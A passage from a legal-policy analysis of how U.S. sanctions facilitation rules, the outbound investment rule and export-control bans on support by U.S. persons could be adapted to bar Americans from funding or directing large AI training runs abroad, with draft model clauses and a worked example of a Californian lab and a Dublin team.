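The licence was based on the assumption that Americans could safely make the first decision if they stayed out of the daily work. That suits trade, where many separate sales follow the decision to enter a market. A training run is different, because the decision to start it may also settle the model's size, budget and purpose. A similar licence for AI would let executives in San Francisco decide all of this and then hand the run to staff in London, so it would permit much of the direction that the ban was supposed to prevent. An AI rule that allowed handovers would have to forbid Americans from making the initial decision.

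### What the evasion clauses add

Both sets of rules also ban evasion generally. The Treasury Department's *Evasions; attempts; causing violations; conspiracies*, section 560.203 of the Iran regulations, bans any transaction that evades or avoids a prohibition, has the purpose of doing so, causes a violation or attempts one. It also bans conspiracies. The outbound rule's version, the Treasury Department's *Evasions; attempts; causing violations; conspiracies* (2024), section 850.604, is nearly identical but covers any "action". The difference matters because a resignation or a change of job title is an action but hardly a transaction.

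The ban on directing applies only to U.S. persons, but the outbound rule's evasion clause is broader. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) says that "any person" who evades the rule or causes a violation may owe a penalty. Suppose the American partner in Luxembourg formally recuses but privately tells a Swiss colleague to vote for the purchase. The American has probably directed the deal. The ban on directing doesn't apply to the Swiss colleague, who might still be liable under the evasion clause for helping to stage the recusal. Collecting a penalty from someone who lives and works in Luxembourg could be difficult, however.

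The clause also helps against changes that exist only on paper. The partner might resign as a director and become a "senior adviser", with the same pay and the same influence over what the fund buys. The final rule dropped senior advisers, but the Treasury could argue that the partner still has executive responsibilities, whatever the title, and that the change was meant to avoid the ban. The second argument would be useful if the partner's new duties were vague enough to make the first uncertain.

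The government can enforce the bans on attempts and conspiracies before a deal closes. Two managers who agree to send Iranian orders through a foreign affiliate may have broken the sanctions rules before any order arrives. Anyone who aids or abets a violation of the outbound rule can also face its criminal penalties.

Recusal under the outbound rule almost certainly does not violate the ban on actions that "avoid" a prohibition, though the ban's literal wording might seem to cover it. Under section 850.303(b), an American who takes the listed recusal steps has not exercised their authority, so there is no violation to avoid. The Iran regulations have no equivalent list, so OFAC's distinction between blanket policies and one-off abstentions matters more there. A company that relied on a one-off abstention could face a charge of evasion as well as facilitation.

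An evasion clause would be most useful against a handover that a lab had arranged in stages. Suppose a San Francisco lab closes its London office, and a week later the forty researchers there form their own company and start the training run the lab had planned, with the lab's promise to buy the finished model. Closing an office and starting a company are both lawful, and the promise to buy might not count as financing. But an evasion clause would let the government treat the steps as one plan and ask what they were for.

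If the researchers had instead left on their own initiative, with money from investors in Europe and no promise from the lab, their departure would not have been evasion. The two companies might look much alike from the outside for some time. To tell them apart, investigators would need the lab's emails, its contracts with the researchers, and the names of the people who agreed to pay for the chips.

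## The export-control ban on support by U.S. persons

The Commerce Department's export rules ban U.S. persons from helping with some foreign work without a licence. The ban depends on what the foreigner is making and, in most cases, where, whereas the two Treasury clauses depend on whether a U.S. person could lawfully do the same thing. An American may therefore need a licence to help a Chinese company make advanced chips, even though making them is lawful in Arizona.

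### What counts as support

As of August 2026, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (Section 744.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations) bars U.S. persons from "supporting" certain foreign activities without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The activities include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, though for some weapons the ban covers only certain countries. They also include military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries.

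Section 744.6 bars an American welder who works for a Turkish company from repairing a Turkish pump at a foreign nerve-gas plant, even if nothing on the site came from the United States. The ban applies because the welder is American, even though ordinary export controls would not apply to the pump.

"Support" includes shipping a foreign item between foreign countries, or transferring it within one, if the American knows that it is for a forbidden use. It also includes facilitating such a shipment, as well as "any contract, service, or employment" that the American knows may assist or benefit the forbidden use. The section's examples include financing, negotiating, and storage.

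The word "employment" makes this ban broader than the Treasury's ban on knowingly directing. The Treasury's outbound investment rule lets an American become chief scientist of a Chinese AI developer. Section 744.6 would require that scientist, or even a junior engineer, to get a licence if they knew the work might benefit Chinese military intelligence, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

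Unlike OFAC's facilitation ban, section 744.6 applies only if the American knew or should have known about the forbidden use, a standard close to the one in the outbound rule.

The ban's main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security used that act to extend the ban to support for foreign military intelligence. In July 2024 the bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to other military users and to military production. The August 2026 text does not include that extension.

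BIS can also notify U.S. persons, by letter or in the Federal Register, that a particular activity needs a licence because it could involve support of these kinds. It can do so by telephone if a signed notice follows within two working days. This power allowed BIS to apply a rule about weapons to chipmaking.

### The October 2022 rule on Chinese chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of American chip-making equipment to China. But Chinese factories also buy equipment from other countries, and some of it contains too little American technology for U.S. item controls to apply. To cover this equipment, BIS required U.S. persons to get a licence, from 12 October, to ship it to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, to facilitate the shipments, or to service the equipment, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022).

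BIS argued that helping to make advanced chips could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. One commenter objected that no allied government had told its citizens anything similar. If the argument holds, BIS might apply it to AI. It could say that a powerful model might help somebody make a biological weapon, and require U.S. persons to get a licence before working on such a model abroad. The biological weapons ban applies worldwide, so the requirement would cover work in London as well as Beijing. A court might think the link between a general-purpose model and a weapon too remote, but the link between a memory chip and a weapon is not obviously closer.

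BIS also limited people's ability to avoid the ban by not knowing what a factory makes. If an American engineer services a Japanese machine at a Chinese chip factory and cannot find out whether the factory makes advanced chips, the engineer still needs a licence for most types of chip-making equipment. An AI clause could copy this approach by requiring an American who could not learn the size of a foreign training run to treat it as a large one. That would make the ban much harder to evade, but many people helping with small runs would need licences too.

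On 28 October, three weeks after announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published answers to common questions. The version in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explains that the chip clauses cover people who authorise a shipment, deliver the items or service them. They do not cover clerical work such as arranging freight or preparing financial documents, unless the clerk knows of a violation. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) describes the permitted work as help with a project that a non-U.S. person has already approved.

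Under the export-control ban, a Dutch manager could approve the sale of a Dutch machine to a Chinese factory, and an American clerk could book the plane. OFAC's Sudan interpretation was stricter because it exempted clerical work only if the work did not further the trade.

In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined facilitating a shipment as making it easier "by helping to bring about" the shipment. In reply to a commenter, BIS said that administrative staff who were only carrying out someone else's decision could provide IT, financial and personnel services, process orders, collect payments and refer business to non-U.S. persons.

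The last permission is surprising, because OFAC treats referring Iranian business to a foreigner as facilitation, but it is probably narrower than it sounds. A receptionist in California may forward a Chinese customer's email to a colleague in the Netherlands, but a sales director who decided to move the whole Chinese account there could not safely rely on the permission. BIS also said that American managers would need a licence for any oversight that involved decisions to ship restricted items.

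BIS added that American staff of multinational companies can comply by "simply excluding themselves" from restricted work. It did not repeat OFAC's warning that stepping aside from a single deal might itself be a violation, but it warned companies not to keep information from their American executives to avoid the licence requirement.

### What happened to the American staff

When the rule came out, 43 Americans held senior executive posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Jeong's *What about US export controls*. Most were chief executives, vice-presidents or similar. Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* explains that several had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before returning to China. The rule may have affected hundreds of people, including less senior staff.

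Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its staff in the United States, including foreign nationals living there, to stop serving Chinese customers, as TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022) reports. The American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* (2022).

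Chinese companies did the same with their own employees. Naura, a Beijing equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, according to a source quoted by Pan. Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022) relays a Financial Times report that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave and that several already had. The Financial Times could not establish how many citizens and green card holders would have to go. YMTC's long-serving chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a U.S. passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule came out. Two people told the newspaper that he did so because of pressure from Washington, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*.

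An American could also have kept the job by giving up U.S. citizenship. Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges* cites industry executives who said this would be hard to do quickly, since many of those affected had families and assets in the United States. The reports from October 2022 describe people leaving or changing duties, but do not show how many later gave up their citizenship.

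ASML is the clearest example of foreign staff taking over. Its finance chief said it could keep shipping less advanced machines to China from Europe, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), and the company expected the American measures to indirectly affect only about 5 per cent of its order backlog. ASML had a large non-American workforce that already knew the machines, so it mostly had to reassign the work. A lab with an experienced London team would be in a similar position.

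YMTC probably had a harder time. People quoted in Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* said some of the Americans who left had been key to its progress in memory chips. An article carried by Yole Group reported that, a week after the rule came out, YMTC was offering new graduates generous salaries and the right to buy homes in Wuhan at 40 per cent below the market price. But new graduates cannot replace engineers with twenty years' experience, and the offers do not show who took over the vacant posts. Another Chinese equipment maker, AMEC, said in late October that its business was running normally, according to the South China Morning Post, but a listed company had good reason to say so three weeks after the rule even if it was untrue.

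Some companies may have gone further than they had to. ASML, Naura and YMTC all gave their instructions before BIS published its answers on 28 October. Under those answers, the restriction did not cover development work that was not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items. An American at Naura who only designed new machines might have been able to continue. The Spokesman-Review reported that the restriction on U.S. persons appeared to have led some companies to suspend trade with China altogether.

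### Why the effect of losing staff is hard to measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the Chinese chip industry's access to American engineers and American machines in a single rule, and the two restrictions took effect within five days of each other. IndustryWeek's *US Places Chinese Chipmakers on Trade Blacklist* (2022) reports that in December 2022 the Commerce Department also put YMTC on its Entity List, which cuts companies off from American technology. Global sales of memory chips were falling too. If YMTC developed its next chip more slowly than planned, any of these could be the reason.

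Share prices are weak evidence of the ban's effect. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, a large Chinese chipmaker, lost 9.3 per cent of its value in three days, but investors were reacting to the whole package of export controls.

The losses of staff and equipment also affect each other. A factory that cannot buy new machines depends more on engineers who can get better results from old ones, so losing those engineers harms it more. RSIS (2022), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that the restrictions on U.S. persons might also cut off maintenance of advanced machines already in China. Adding separate staff and equipment effects together would therefore be misleading, even with good data.

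A better test would compare Chinese companies that faced the same equipment restrictions but had different numbers of American engineers. Company filings often list executives' nationalities, and the Wall Street Journal used such filings for its count. The nationalities of the engineers who run the production lines matter more for this question but would be much harder to obtain.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department added more chip factories, equipment makers and investment companies to the Entity List, which suggests that the 2022 restrictions together had not ended China's efforts to make advanced chips. According to Fortune (2024), a senior official said the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American technology to "indigenously produce advanced semiconductors". The clauses on U.S. persons were still in force as of August 2026, so BIS presumably still thought American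 help was worth denying.

YMTC's experience is the closest test of what happens when a law removes American staff and leaves foreign staff in place, but its lesson for AI is limited. Chip companies depend on machines that only a few suppliers make, and foreign engineers cannot make up for losing access to them. A London team that could rent chips in Norway would lose only its American staff. It might recover faster than YMTC, particularly if it had already worked on the lab's models.

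### The cost to Americans abroad

Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, wrote that the rule could make Americans at YMTC choose between their jobs and their nationality. Their Chinese or German colleagues did not face that choice.

The rule also affected Americans who did not work for Chinese companies. In *米国が著しく強化した対中輸出規制についての補足的 QA 風解説* (2022), a guide to the new controls, the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC told companies that their American staff could not take part in exporting, installing, operating or maintaining equipment for China, even Japanese machines outside U.S. item controls. A Japanese manager hiring a service engineer for the Chinese market therefore had a reason to prefer a non-American. BIS accepted that the rule had created a "disincentive to employ U.S. persons", but did not estimate in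 its explanation how many jobs had been lost as a result.

The American chip industry objected too. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) described the new controls, including those on U.S. persons, as complex and unilateral. Other commenters argued that controls applied only by the United States would encourage foreign companies to avoid American products, and by the same argument, controls on U.S. persons would encourage them to avoid American employees.

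BIS responded in October 2023 with an exclusion that took effect that November. The chip clauses no longer apply to individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a listed allied country such as the Netherlands or Japan. The company must not be majority-owned by an entity headquartered in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. Freelancers qualify only for the work they do for such companies.

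The exclusion protects only individuals. An American engineer at ASML may service a Dutch machine in Shanghai, but ASML's American subsidiary still needs a licence to provide the same service. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) that the purpose was "to eliminate discrimination against U.S. person employees" of companies based in allied countries.

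The 2023 exclusion answers the complaint of the American in Tokyo fairly well. It does not help the Americans who had left YMTC, and BIS did not intend it to. It also does not cover Americans at companies based in countries that are not on the allied lists, such as the United Arab Emirates, or at European companies that a Chinese group has bought. Employers that began keeping Americans away from Chinese customers in 2022 may also be slow to notice that the exclusion means they no longer need to.

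BIS could accept the exclusion because it expected allied governments to have or adopt suitable controls. Without those controls, the exclusion would leave a large loophole. Suppose Congress barred U.S. persons from supporting large training runs abroad and copied the exclusion. The San Francisco lab could spin off its London team as an independent British company. The lab's best American researchers could then resign, join the British company and train the model there, although the lab itself could not help. To prevent this, Congress would have to omit the exclusion and accept the harm to Americans' job prospects, unless Britain had a similar ban.

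### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the ban on support to AI training. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence when the person knows that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The first two are supplying advanced chips to a data centre and transferring chips already there, for training on behalf of companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The third is a U.S. person providing any support, or performing "any contract, service, or employment", that may assist such training.

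The third activity need not involve American chips. An American engineer in Singapore who fixed the training code for a Chinese customer's model could need a licence even if the model were trained on Chinese chips in a Malaysian data centre.

The condition about military or weapons use makes the statement much narrower. An American who helps a Chinese retailer train a customer-service chatbot does not need a licence under it. General-purpose models are harder to judge, because the people who train them seldom know everyone who will use them. Kendler (2022) argued in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work. A prosecutor might use that argument to claim that an American should have known where a model would end up. The case would be weak without evidence about the particular customer, but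 a cautious employer might still turn the work down.

The exclusions for clerical work and for employees of allied companies do not apply here, because they cover only the chip clauses and the AI statement rests on the older ban on support for weapons and military intelligence. An American accountant at a British cloud company may therefore be providing prohibited support by preparing the invoices for a training run, knowing that the model is for Chinese military intelligence.

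BIS also addressed foreigners who might take an American's place. It said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support such uses on behalf of Chinese companies, even if they had broken no American rule. It had earlier made a similar threat against foreigners who direct U.S. persons to do restricted chip work. The threat is serious for a cloud company that needs a steady supply of American chips, but less so for a small team that already has its chips or rents them.

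The policy statement is guidance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes it as telling industry about BIS's approach to enforcement. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* (2025), an entry in a database of technology rules, lists it as adopted. By August 2026, BIS had not written it into section 744.6, which still did not mention AI training. The statement's standing in late 2026 is therefore less certain than that of the chip clauses.

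Withdrawing the statement may not matter much, because BIS presented it as an application of existing rules. An American who knowingly helped train a model for Chinese military intelligence would still be providing a service that benefits a forbidden end use. But a lawyer would be less confident that BIS would pursue the case.

None of this would affect the forty researchers in London, who are not working for a Chinese customer or building a weapon. But the export-control wording would suit a ban on offshore training better than either Treasury clause does. A single ban on any contract, service or employment that may assist a forbidden training run would cover the executive who pays for it, the researcher who advises on it and the engineer who repairs its code.

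## Writing a ban on funding and directing offshore training

Neither Treasury clause would stop a San Francisco lab from paying for the London training run as long as American law allows the run itself. Congress would have to decide which training U.S. persons may not do themselves before it could ban them from helping with that training offshore.

### The missing prohibition

As of early December 2026, no federal or state law bans training a large AI model or requires a licence for it. Two large states do now regulate the industry, so *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) goes a little far in describing it as unchecked by any higher authority in the United States.

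California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing, though not from training, a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

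SB 53 treats anyone who "initiated" the training of a large model as a developer, so a lab that ordered a training run in London might have to give California the usual documents about the model, but it would not have to stop the run. A state also could not easily add a ban on helping foreigners. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state clause about training in London could face the same objection if Congress had legislated on the subject.

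The computing limits in the outbound investment rule do not help either, because they apply to the computing used by the Chinese company that receives the money. An American lab may not buy shares in a Shanghai company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, but it may train its own model with 10^27 operations in Texas.

### What the federal bills would forbid

Congress has many AI bills before it but has passed none that would regulate training. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

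Most of the stronger bills regulate release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, gives the Act's threshold as more than 10^26 operations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

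A facilitation clause attached to a release rule would do little about offshore training. It would stop an American from helping a foreign team launch a model, but the American could fund the whole training run and withdraw the day before the launch. If the model's owner wanted it only for internal research, the team might never launch it.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues think the act could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

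Limits of this kind would fit badly with the sanctions test, which depends on whether "a U.S. person" could lawfully do what the foreigner is doing. Suppose CAISI limited the computing that one lab could use, and that lab then paid for a larger run in London. Another American company, under no such limit, could lawfully carry out the same run, so the lab's lawyer would argue that the run was not forbidden to U.S. persons. Congress would have to base the test on what the particular lab bound by the order could lawfully do.

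The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would supply a suitable prohibition. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and developers would then need a federal charter. Wilkins adds that the department's secretary could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. A changing threshold would complicate any ban on assisting such work, because a bank might lend for a run that was under the limit in March and over it in June. The statute would have to specify the date on which a run is measured against the limit.

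Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

### Why a duty is a poor foundation

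Suppose Congress imposed duties on developers, as the states have, but went further by requiring every American developer to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, before any large training run. Suppose it also added a facilitation clause like the one in the Iran sanctions. An American bank then lends $50 million to an independent French developer, which trains a large model without writing a safety case.

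An American who did the same would have broken the law, so the loan seems to fail the sanctions test. But the offence would be failing to write the document, and the loan, which paid for chips, did not contribute to that failure. The bank could argue that it had financed a lawful activity by a company that also neglected some paperwork, and a court might well agree.

Congress could avoid the argument by turning the duty into a condition that no U.S. person may train a model above a certain size without an approved safety case. A run without one would then be unlawful, and paying for it would plainly be facilitation. The Risk Evaluation Act puts this kind of condition on deployment.

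But under a conditional ban, someone has to approve the French developer's safety case. The developer has no reason to file one in Washington and might not be allowed to. Read literally, the clause would then forbid American help with every large foreign run, even one with a better safety case than any American lab had written. American cloud companies would have to drop the French developer as a customer. A charter requirement would cause the same problem, since a foreign company might be unable to get one. Congress could accept approvals from listed foreign regulators, but few governments approve training runs, so the list might be empty at first.

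Alternatively, Congress could require any American who finances a large foreign training run to obtain a safety case from the developer and keep a copy. This would be workable because banks already collect documents about their borrowers, but they would be poor judges of whether a safety case was any good.

### Proposals that come close

No bill in Congress appears to adapt either Treasury clause to training runs, but two would forbid Americans some kinds of help.

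The Sanders–Casar bill would penalise funding certain AI systems as well as building them. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to greatly accelerate AI research. A funding ban worded this way would not need the sanctions test, because it applies whoever builds the system. Courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, but an American who paid from California for such a system in London might still break the ban, because the money would leave from the United States.

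An investor can learn a training run's budget in advance and estimate how much computing it buys, but nobody can be sure before training whether the model will have traits such as the ability to speed up AI research. A size limit is cruder than a ban based on traits, but much easier for a funder to obey. Reason also argues that, by the sponsors' own account, systems already in use have these traits, so the ban would make it unlawful to fund most leading labs.

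The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds penalties for anyone who tries to "circumvent" the bans, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It does not mention directing a foreigner's work, and for work abroad it relies on international agreements and export controls. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A ban on American help would answer part of that objection if the worry is that American labs will move their work abroad, but it would not answer a worry about Chinese labs.

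Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, is much closer to a ban on support. It would bar U.S. persons from intentionally conducting AI research in China, or for or with a Chinese company, university or government body, and from aiding and abetting such research. It would also bar them from knowingly lending to, or holding an interest in, Chinese AI developers with certain links to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses. A company that broke the research ban would face a criminal fine of up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts and licences, and an individual would face a fine of up to $1 million.

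Hawley's bill treats any company that a U.S. person controls as a U.S. person, so it would directly bind a lab's English subsidiary. But its definition does not seem to cover foreigners who are merely in the United States. Both Treasury rules would bind a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but under Hawley's bill that engineer could apparently do the forbidden research from there. The bill also concerns only China, so a London team with no Chinese partner could go ahead.

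Other members of Congress have proposed only to study the movement of AI work abroad. congress.wiki's *AI Sovereignty Act* (2025) summarises a House bill that would give the Commerce Department 240 days to report which countries are receiving critical AI work and whom American organisations are working with there.

### Three model clauses

Suppose Congress first passed this underlying prohibition:

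> No U.S. person may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations in total, wherever the training happens, without a licence.

The words "in total" count all earlier training of the same model, so that a developer cannot split one run into two. A "covered run" is any training, by anyone, that this rule would forbid to a U.S. person without a licence. Congress could then ban three sorts of involvement with covered runs by foreign persons. The first clause deals with help:

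> No U.S. person may approve, finance, guarantee or otherwise assist a foreign person's covered run. Financing includes giving or lending computing capacity, paying in advance for the trained model, and doing either through an intermediary.

Its verbs come from sanctions law, with "run" in place of "transaction". The second sentence is necessary because AI companies often provide computing power instead of money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) covers a loan only if it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of profits or a seat on the board, so it would not cover a lab that gave away chip time. The mention of intermediaries does follow the Treasury's rule, which treats an investment made through an intermediary as the investor's own.

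The second clause deals with direction:

> No U.S. person may decide the purpose, size, data or schedule of a covered run, or instruct a foreign person on any of them. This ban applies from the first plan until training ends, whether or not the U.S. person has a position at the foreign developer.

This clause would bind a customer who ordered the run from outside and would apply for the whole run, unlike the outbound rule's ban on directing.

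The third clause deals with handovers:

> No U.S. person may change its own procedures or a foreign person's, or give up a power of approval, so that a covered run can go ahead without a U.S. person's involvement. No U.S. person may refer to a foreign person a project that this law prohibits the U.S. person from carrying out.

The ban borrows from the Iran regulations on changed procedures and referrals. Congress could add a presumption that any transfer of staff, budget or authority after the bill was introduced had the forbidden purpose, unless the lab showed otherwise.

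The ban on help is broad enough to cover most direction, since telling engineers what to train assists them. A separate ban on direction would still be useful if lobbying or a court narrowed the word "assist" to money and equipment. It would also let Congress set a different penalty, such as a multiple of the cost of the training run, because an instruction has no transaction value to base a fine on.

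### A lab in California and 60 engineers in Dublin

Suppose a Californian lab owns an Irish company with 60 engineers in Dublin, all of them foreign persons. The lab gives the company $200 million in cloud credits, which the company uses to rent chips. The lab's research chief, an American in San Francisco, sets the engineers' targets in a video call every Monday for twelve weeks. The engineers run the training.

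Whether this is a covered run depends on the price of computing. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $200 million buys 100 million chip-hours and about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the limit. The price and speed are rough assumptions, and better chips would do more operations for the same money.

The lab breaks the ban on help when it grants the credits, and so does any finance executive in the United States who approves the grant. A clause copied from the Iran regulations would probably also cover both, because renting chips is a transaction and the credits pay for it. The company uses the credits gradually, so Congress could treat each month's use as new financing. The lab would then have a reason to cancel the rest as soon as it learned that the run had passed the limit. An American cloud provider would also be assisting, but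 a Norwegian one would not.

The research chief breaks the ban on direction with each Monday call. OFAC counted each online meeting as a separate violation in the case of the Iranian software adviser, and the same approach would give 12 violations here. At the current sanctions maximum of $377,700 each, the penalties would total at most about $4.5 million, or just over 2 per cent of what the lab spent on computing. A clause copied from the outbound rule might not cover the chief, who holds no position at the Irish company in Dublin. The government would have to show that the weekly calls amounted to executive responsibilities there.

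The 60 engineers do nothing unlawful, because they are foreigners working abroad for a foreign company. But an engineer who continued the work during a week in San Francisco would directly violate the underlying prohibition. If Congress also copied the Iran rule on foreign subsidiaries, the Irish company would itself be in violation and the lab would owe the penalty. No one would have to trace the credits or find out what was said in the Monday discussions.

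The table assumes that Congress has passed the underlying prohibition. Without it, everything in the table would be lawful.

| Act | Iran facilitation rules, copied | Outbound directing clause, copied | Model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab grants $200 million in credits | Probably forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Chief sets weekly targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| 60 engineers run the training | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
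| Chief recuses, credits continue | Credits probably forbidden | Not covered | Credits forbidden |
| Lab prepays for the model | Probably forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Lab sells the company and cuts all ties | Depends on purpose | Not covered | Depends on purpose |

### Recusal, prepayment and sale

If the research chief stops joining the calls after the third Monday and the head of the Dublin office sets the targets from then on, the chief has still broken the ban on direction three times. The lab remains liable for the credits, because recusal protects only the person who steps out.

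If the lab's rules required head office to approve each week's targets, and the chief waived that rule so that Dublin could continue, the chief also made a forbidden handover. Someone who stops work without arranging a successor or leaving a plan has not made one. A careful lawyer would therefore tell the chief to resign from the project before it started and to write nothing down for the next person. The clause is meant to produce roughly this result, even though it is bad management.

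The law should still allow recusal for Americans on the boards of independent foreign developers. Congress could copy the outbound rule's list of what a recused person must avoid and add managing the training run.

In the second variation, the lab gives no credits but pays the Irish company $200 million in advance for access to the finished model. This case is harder because customers often pay for software in advance. The ban on help covers "paying in advance for the trained model", so it would clearly cover a contract that named the model. The lab would therefore avoid naming it, perhaps by prepaying for three years of general research services, and the Irish company would spend the money on chips within a month.

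A numerical test would help here. The outbound rule already uses one to decide whether a holding company counts as a restricted Chinese business, for example if more than half of its revenue or capital spending runs through restricted companies. An AI statute could similarly presume that a U.S. customer had financed a covered run if its advance payments exceeded half of the cost. A lower threshold would be safer, because three American customers could otherwise each pay a third without triggering the presumption. An American bank that paid $5 million for a year's use of a French developer's existing model would be well below either threshold.

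The presumption would not help where the foreign developer could pay for the training run without the American customer. In that case, the advance payment is probably an ordinary purchase, even if it is large.

In the last variation, the lab sells the Irish company to a fund in Abu Dhabi before the run begins. The bans on help and direction would still apply, so the lab could not supply credits to its former subsidiary, just as it could not supply them to an unrelated company. If the lab lent the fund part of the purchase price or promised to buy the finished model, investigators could treat either as financing.

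If the lab sells the company outright for cash, it stops funding the work, the chief stops calling, and the 60 engineers train the model for their new owner. Only the ban on handovers might apply, and the government would have to show that the lab sold the company so that the run could go ahead. The government would have a stronger case if the lab had planned the run itself and sold the team a month after Congress passed the ban. A lab that sold a team it no longer wanted to a buyer with its own plans should not be liable, and would not be under the model clause. The sale might also include the model's code and weights, which remain a concern regardless of the price or the change of owner.

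### What the American must know

Legislators can choose from several standards of intent. OFAC's civil penalties require no fault. The outbound rule requires knowledge, which includes what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Hawley's research ban applies only to intentional acts, and the Sanders–Casar bill would impose criminal penalties for reckless ones.

Requiring intent would make the ban on facilitation almost useless against funding. A lab or an investor could decline to ask how a foreign developer would spend a payment, and the government would have to prove that the payer meant to fund banned training. Liability without fault would be too broad, since it could penalise a cloud company whose customer lied about splitting one large training run among ten accounts.

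The outbound rule's standard, combined with a clear rule on when people must ask about a run's size, seems the best starting point for civil penalties. The duty to ask could depend on spending, because a covered run is expensive. On the assumptions used for the Dublin run, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7 per cent of the limit. Congress could exempt anyone who provided less than $10 million in a year from having to ask, unless they actually knew about a covered run. Anyone who provided more would have to get a written statement of the run's planned size, and would be presumed to know its size if they failed to ask. Regulators would have to lower the $10 million figure as chips improved and add together payments from companies under the same owner.

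Criminal penalties should require wilfulness, as they do under IEEPA. A recklessness standard might suit the executives who control the money, but it would also frighten a junior researcher who answered a technical question from Dublin without knowing its purpose. Most of the law's benefit comes from stopping the credits and weekly calls that fund and direct offshore training, and the threat of penalties for executives already does that.

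The ban on direction can use the same knowledge standard without much trouble, because a person who sets the size of a training run knows its size.

### Ordinary business

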